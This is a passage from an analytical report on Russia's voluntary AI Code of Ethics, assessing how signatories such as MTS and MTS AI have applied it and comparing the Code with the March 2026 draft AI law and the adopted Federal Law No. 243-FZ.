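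The Commission presented its longest publication, *The White Paper on Ethics in AI*, at the AI Journey conference in December 2024. The book covers 42 questions, beginning with the trolley problem. Some concern using AI to predict crimes or break bad news to patients, and one is whether AI should apologise publicly if it offends someone. The editors offer practical recommendations as a starting point for discussion and say these are not universal answers. That is reasonable for a book about unsettled questions, but it makes the White Paper a poor standard for judging whether a signatory has broken the Code.

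The Alliance also presented a separate code for AI in medicine and healthcare, with a signing ceremony on 25 April 2025. The Commission's medical working group included people from Kazan State Medical University, a Tomsk medical research centre and several medical AI developers, such as Webiomed and SberMedII.

### Assessments of compliance

The Commission should prepare a report every year on how signatories are carrying out the Code. Its working group on effectiveness is responsible for developing criteria and assessing signatories against them. Neither an annual report nor an assessment of any named company appears to be public. The Commission may have produced them for the Supervisory Council, but the public cannot tell which signatories have appointed officers or changed their products.

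MGIMO's survey is the nearest available substitute, but it does not separate signatories from other companies. The MGIMO AI Centre has also developed an index of how much attention Russian businesses pay to AI ethics. The centre's *Elaboration of the methodological basis for calculation of subindex_business* lists indicators that include spending on ethics, transparent policies and participation in national and international work on the subject, but a company could score well on these and still release a discriminatory algorithm.

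In October 2024, Neznamov and Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration presented the second annual awards for promoting AI ethics, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Forum* (2024).

### What MTS has done since signing

At the 2021 forum, MTS's chief executive, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, said businesses should limit themselves without waiting for binding regulation, according to Kommersant. The best-documented part of MTS's work since then is its participation in the Commission, including Rego's work on recommendation algorithms.

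Elena Suragina, who co-wrote the August 2021 article on AI ethics, was an early member. An older version of the AI Alliance's website lists her as head of the ecosystem regulatory support group at MTS. She also contributed to the White Paper with Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues, as head of the working group on best practices, but the book does not mention MTS next to her name.

By April 2026 Suragina was no longer on the Commission, and Alexander Krainov of Yandex led the best-practices group. She still appeared on the membership lists of four working groups, three of which gave MTS as her employer, but these lists may be out of date.

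Lyudmila Bokova was a member of the Commission by then. The Commission's page lists her as a project manager at MTS and president of the Agency for Support of State Initiatives. The agency has also signed the Code, so it is not certain that she represents MTS on the Commission.

These positions give MTS influence over how others interpret the Code, but they reveal little about its own products. MTS does not appear to have named its AI ethics officer publicly. *From Principles to Practice* (Global Digital Forum, 2025) states that signatories can nominate their officers for the Commission, so Suragina could plausibly be that officer, but no public document gives her that title.

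### What MTS AI has done

MTS AI's clearest commitment is the 13 March 2024 declaration on generative AI. Sber, Yandex and six universities and research institutes, including HSE University and Skoltech, also adopted it. The declaration covers models that generate text, images and sound. According to MTS AI, it contains principles on safety, transparency, sensitive topics, misuse and false information, and on teaching users what the models can and cannot do.

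Dmitry Markov, the executive director who signed for MTS AI, linked the declaration to the Code and said good training data is important for avoiding misinformation. He did not announce any new tests, deadlines or product changes. A Dmitry Markov from VisionLabs, very likely the same man, belongs to the Commission's working group on justice.

MTS AI's compliance page has a statement by the chief executive about the Code's principles and, below it, a list of the rules and documents the company follows. The list's five entries cover business conduct, corruption, conflicts of interest, business partners and gifts. It does not include the AI Code of Ethics. The page gives a general compliance address for questions and does not mention an AI ethics officer.

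The first document on the list, MTS AI's *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics* (2021), is much stricter than the AI Code. All employees and directors must follow it and take training on it at least once every two years. Anyone who breaks it can face disciplinary action, including dismissal. Staff can report violations anonymously through a hotline run by an outside company, and MTS AI promises to protect those who report in good faith.

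But the conduct code has no specific rules for building or testing AI. It acknowledges that innovations carry risks and commits the company to taking responsibility for the consequences. Staff must handle personal data carefully and should not cheat or manipulate customers. An engineer who leaked customers' recordings would clearly be breaking the code, but it is much less clear that one who released a voice assistant without checking whether it understood regional accents would be.

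MTS AI could close this gap by making the AI Code of Ethics an internal regulation, since staff can already report breaches of company regulations through the same channels. There is no public sign that it has done so, or that it has named an AI ethics officer, published an audit of its systems against the Code or attributed any product change to it. It may have done some of this privately. It could make such work public by following the Commission's transparency recommendations and publishing the test results and known weaknesses of its Cotype language model.

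## Criticism of a voluntary code and the 2026 AI law

The most serious criticism of Russia's voluntary approach is that large technology companies used it to avoid binding rules. Papyshev and Yarime (2022), in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, made this argument after 50 interviews with policymakers, academics and representatives of AI companies in Russia.

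### A gift to the industry

Papyshev and Yarime found that the companies had strongly influenced Russia's approach to AI and had seen a chance to escape oversight by removing concrete measures from the policy. That left unenforceable ethical principles that the industry would apply to itself.

They call this a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. In their account, the government gave it deliberately because it thought the public would benefit more from local innovation than from consumer protection. The government was also trying to protect the Russian IT sector from sanctions, partly by lifting regulatory barriers for local companies. Although the government did not intend to harm the public, the gift made ethics washing possible, in which a company professes ethical principles to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing its conduct.

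Interviews are a sensible way to study motives because people who took part in the negotiations can explain why a measure disappeared, which is not clear from the final text. But people misremember, and some exaggerate their own influence or their opponents'. Interviews also cannot establish what the government would have done without the companies' lobbying. The study identifies an opportunity for ethics washing but does not prove that MTS or any other signatory took it.

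The government could reply that this was a reasonable choice, because strict rules might have left Russians with fewer local products and can also favour large companies. Bobrov's *Закон для нейросети* ("A law for the neural network", 2026), published in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, points out that big companies can afford expert reviews, tests and lawyers, while the same costs could be a serious obstacle for small developers. This is a fair argument against expensive rules, but it is less convincing against cheap ones, such as requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

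### Vague wording

In August 2022 another critic, Ludmila Bogatyreva, objected that the Code's provision on human supervision was vague. It applies only "where reasonably applicable", and the company that decides what is reasonable would also have to pay for the human reviewers. A lender could decide that reviewing every refused loan was too expensive, and a customer could not use the Code to prove it wrong.

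In the Code's defence, statutes also use words like "reasonable", because no legislator can foresee every case. A rule strict enough for medical diagnosis would be far too strict for film recommendations. But courts gradually settle the meaning of a vague statute by deciding disputes. The Commission could do something similar by publishing its opinions on real cases, even without the power to punish anyone. Until it does, companies have to interpret the phrase for themselves.

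### Promises without practice

Anna Serebryanikova of the Big Data Association, an industry group, warned on the day of the signing that the Code could remain only a declaration if companies did not put it into practice. The ethics officers and the Commission are the obvious safeguards against this. A public promise can also give employees, customers and journalists a standard to hold a company to, but only if they can find out what the company does.

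Complaints against signatories would be a better test than promises, but the Commission does not publish a record of complaints and their outcomes. Facial recognition is an obvious area for complaints, and VisionLabs is a signatory. If police used a signatory's software and arrested the wrong person, the Commission could consider the supplier's conduct but not the police's.

The 2026 AI law would not help much either. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice*, it leaves policing and state security to separate laws or presidential acts. For now, general legislation on the police, criminal procedure and personal data applies, none of it written specifically for AI.

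### The case for soft rules

Valentin Malykh, who heads the development of large language models at MWS AI (formerly MTS AI), thinks lawmaking is too slow for AI. He told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that new leading models appeared about every ten days in 2025 and now appear every week. The average bill took about half a year to get through the last State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He compared AI to the internal combustion engine, which changed many industries at once. Each industry already has its own regulations, and he thinks adapting them all quickly is practically impossible.

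This is a good reason not to write rules for particular models, but a weaker reason to avoid rules about how companies treat people. A duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot would not go out of date when a better chatbot was released. Malykh also works for a company that such a duty would bind.

Others in the industry suggested ways to address the problem of speed. Sergey Karpovich of the IT group T1 proposed putting principles and liability in a statute and leaving technical requirements to secondary legislation, which is easier to update. Denis Astafiev, founder of the fintech platform SharesPro, wanted the rules to depend on risk. Medical AI would need monitoring, records of failures and new checks after major changes, but applying the same procedures to a greeting card generator would add costs and do little for safety. Both proposals are compatible with binding rules, at least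 where mistakes are dangerous.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended gradual rule-making before the Federation Council in July 2026. He said the government was taking small steps so that its rules would do no harm, according to Goncharuk (2026) in *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* ("The Federation Council approved the basic law on support for AI development"). "First the technology is born, then the rules," he said. Going slowly makes sense if the government learns from each step. Nearly five years of the Code could have produced useful evidence, but without public assessments of compliance, it is hard to say what anyone has learned.

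The Bank of Russia also supports soft regulation, although it has real power over the companies it advises. The bank announced on 9 July 2025, in *Five principles for using AI* (2025), that it had sent financial institutions an advisory code of ethics after studying foreign regulation and discussing the market's practices. The code's five principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse it, and regularly check the quality of their AI. MTS's bank was presumably one of the recipients.

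The Bank of Russia has since said that the market already follows these recommendations, and it planned to compile best practices with financial institutions in 2026. Even if this is right, it is weak evidence that companies follow the AI Alliance's Code. A bank has good reasons to follow its supervisor's advice even when it is voluntary, but the Commission has no comparable power over a telecom company.

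The Global Digital Forum credits the Code's spread partly to its voluntary nature. That is plausible, though an organisation may also sign a voluntary code because signing requires very little of it.

### How the AI law shrank

The Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law for the whole AI market on 18 March 2026. A summary by the law firm KKMP, *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), lists seven principles, including human rights, respect for free will, a risk-based approach and respect for traditional values, all four of which are also in the Code. For a few months, Ruslan Ibragimov's prediction that the Code's provisions would become law seemed to be coming true.

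The draft would have entitled people to know when an AI system had made a decision affecting their rights without human involvement. In cases the government would specify, they could have refused AI and received the service another way. Companies operating AI systems would have had to test them for possible illegal uses, record incidents and appoint someone responsible for safe operation.

Lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government heavily criticised the draft, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets's *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026). It read as though different interest groups had written separate parts, and it gave government bodies broad new powers without resolving the industry's legal problems. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts from the Presidential Council on civil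 legislation also said some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

Businesses particularly disliked the rules for officially recognised Russian models, which required a model to be created solely by Russian citizens and only with Russian data. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) ("Sber fits the sovereign model, Yandex the national one") names the oil company Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries among the opponents. Opponents warned that such rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time new products take to reach the market.

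In June the government replaced the draft with a bill on supporting AI development. The bill had 13 articles instead of 21 and covered only large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other software. It left out the draft's detailed division of liability between developers, operators and users.

People lost the proposed rights while developers kept the promise of state support, which looks like a second regulatory favor to developers. However, the companies' best-documented complaints were about Russian data and developers, not the right to refuse AI, and none of the three companies named above was a founder of the AI Alliance. The government may have dropped the rights because it abandoned its attempt to regulate AI in general.

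The smaller bill entered the Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The Duma held the first reading on 7 July and the other two the next day, as Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reported. President Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The process took about a month, much less than the half-year average that Malykh cited.

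### What the law requires

The law defines a large foundation model as one that performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a human's or better, serves as a basis for other software, suits many different tasks and has at least 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The size threshold is low, since, according to Denuo, the models that businesses use have at least 3 billion parameters. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the threshold crude compared with the European Union's approach, which relies mainly on the amount of computing power used in training.

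The law creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence.

To qualify for either status, a model must be developed by a Russian legal entity under Russian control. It must answer users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country, and pass an assessment of its conformity with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

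According to Goncharuk, a ministry official gave Sber's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but the model still draws on foreign work. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Sber's engineers modelled its architecture on that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

Developers have good commercial reasons to seek one of these statuses, which let them receive state support and train their models on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible. The government can also reserve particular uses for sovereign and national models, such as those in state information systems. These advantages could make the largest developers even stronger. Firm.One (2026), in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* ("The law on supporting the development of AI technologies"),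 warns them that the competition authority might treat them as dominant companies.

In return, their main duties are to take measures to keep the model secure, set rules for its operation and eventual withdrawal, and maintain technical documentation of its main parameters and limitations. Other developers of large models do not have these duties. But anyone who provides a large model must tell users who owns the rights to its output and on what terms they can use it.

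People and companies that break the law are liable, but the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. Developers' duties, copyright rules and labelling requirements follow on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for sovereign or national models, other models already in use there on that date can remain until 1 September 2032, as long as the data stays in Russia.

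By early October 2026, the government had not adopted detailed rules for the assessment of values. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe a plan under which developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then test its answers and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. Officials also want to work with the industry to turn the list of values in a presidential decree into a benchmark.

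### Is labelling compulsory?

The 2026 law gives users the right to label audio and visual content from large models but does not require them to, as *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains. The summaries by sl.legal, Pepeliaev Group and Denuo agree. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, in reporting that the law requires these labels.

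The compulsory part is the technical means of adding a warning. Owners of large models must make it possible to embed a warning in the audio, images or video that the models generate. Content-sharing platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users add one. The March draft did include mandatory labels, which may explain the confusion.

### Which parts of the Code are now binding

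The table compares several subjects in the Code with the March draft and the adopted law, as the law firms summarise them.

| Subject in the Code | March 2026 draft | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | No general duty; users may label audio and visual content |
| Ending an interaction with AI | Right to refuse AI in cases set by the government | No such right |
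| Security | Developers must make models safe | Binding on developers of sovereign and national models |
| Information about a system's limits | Operators must inform users | Developers of sovereign and national models must document the limits |
| Responsibility for harm | Shared according to fault | No detailed rules; general law applies |
| Respect for traditional values | A general principle | A condition of sovereign or national status |

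The Code and the law overlap most clearly on security and documentation, but even there the law's duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. Those duties do not include human supervision or checks for discrimination, so the Code's provisions on them remain voluntary unless other legislation applies. Of the subjects in the table, the law requires an official assessment only for values. A developer seeking national status will have to show that its model respects traditional values, but the law does not require a similar test of whether the model treats men and women equally.

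None of the law firms' summaries mentions the AI Alliance's Code. Firm.One finds one reference to ethics in the law, which lets developers of sovereign and national models help write ethical rules for AI as one of its support measures. Papyshev and Yarime criticised the industry's influence over such rules in 2022, and the law now offers some of that influence as a benefit.

In October 2026 a group of experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI systems that could restore some of the abandoned rights. According to Bobrov, it would let users refuse AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. It would also create a register of trusted AI systems.

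### Whether the law covers MTS AI's models

The law very probably covers MTS AI's Cotype. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that MTS AI builds Cotype on successive versions of Qwen, a family of models from China. According to Pepeliaev Group, anyone who modifies a large model counts as a developer, so building on Qwen does not exempt the company. Cotype versions used by businesses likely exceed 1 billion parameters, though a very small version might not.

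Cotype could not easily qualify as a sovereign model while it depends on Qwen. It could qualify as a national one if the Qwen versions it uses have open-source licences and it meets the other conditions. MWS AI would have to show that the Russian state or Russian citizens with no other nationality control more than half of its votes, directly or through other companies. If the company does not apply, it avoids the three main duties but may lose access to customers that the government requires to use a sovereign or national model.

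The law does not cover much of MTS AI's other work. Denuo says that computer vision and other specialised systems do not count as large foundation models, which would exclude VisionLabs's face recognition. Denuo also counts website recommendation systems as specialised, so the guidelines that Andrey Rego of MTS helped write for them remain voluntary. A voice assistant is harder to classify, because a specialised system may recognise speech while a large language model writes the answers.
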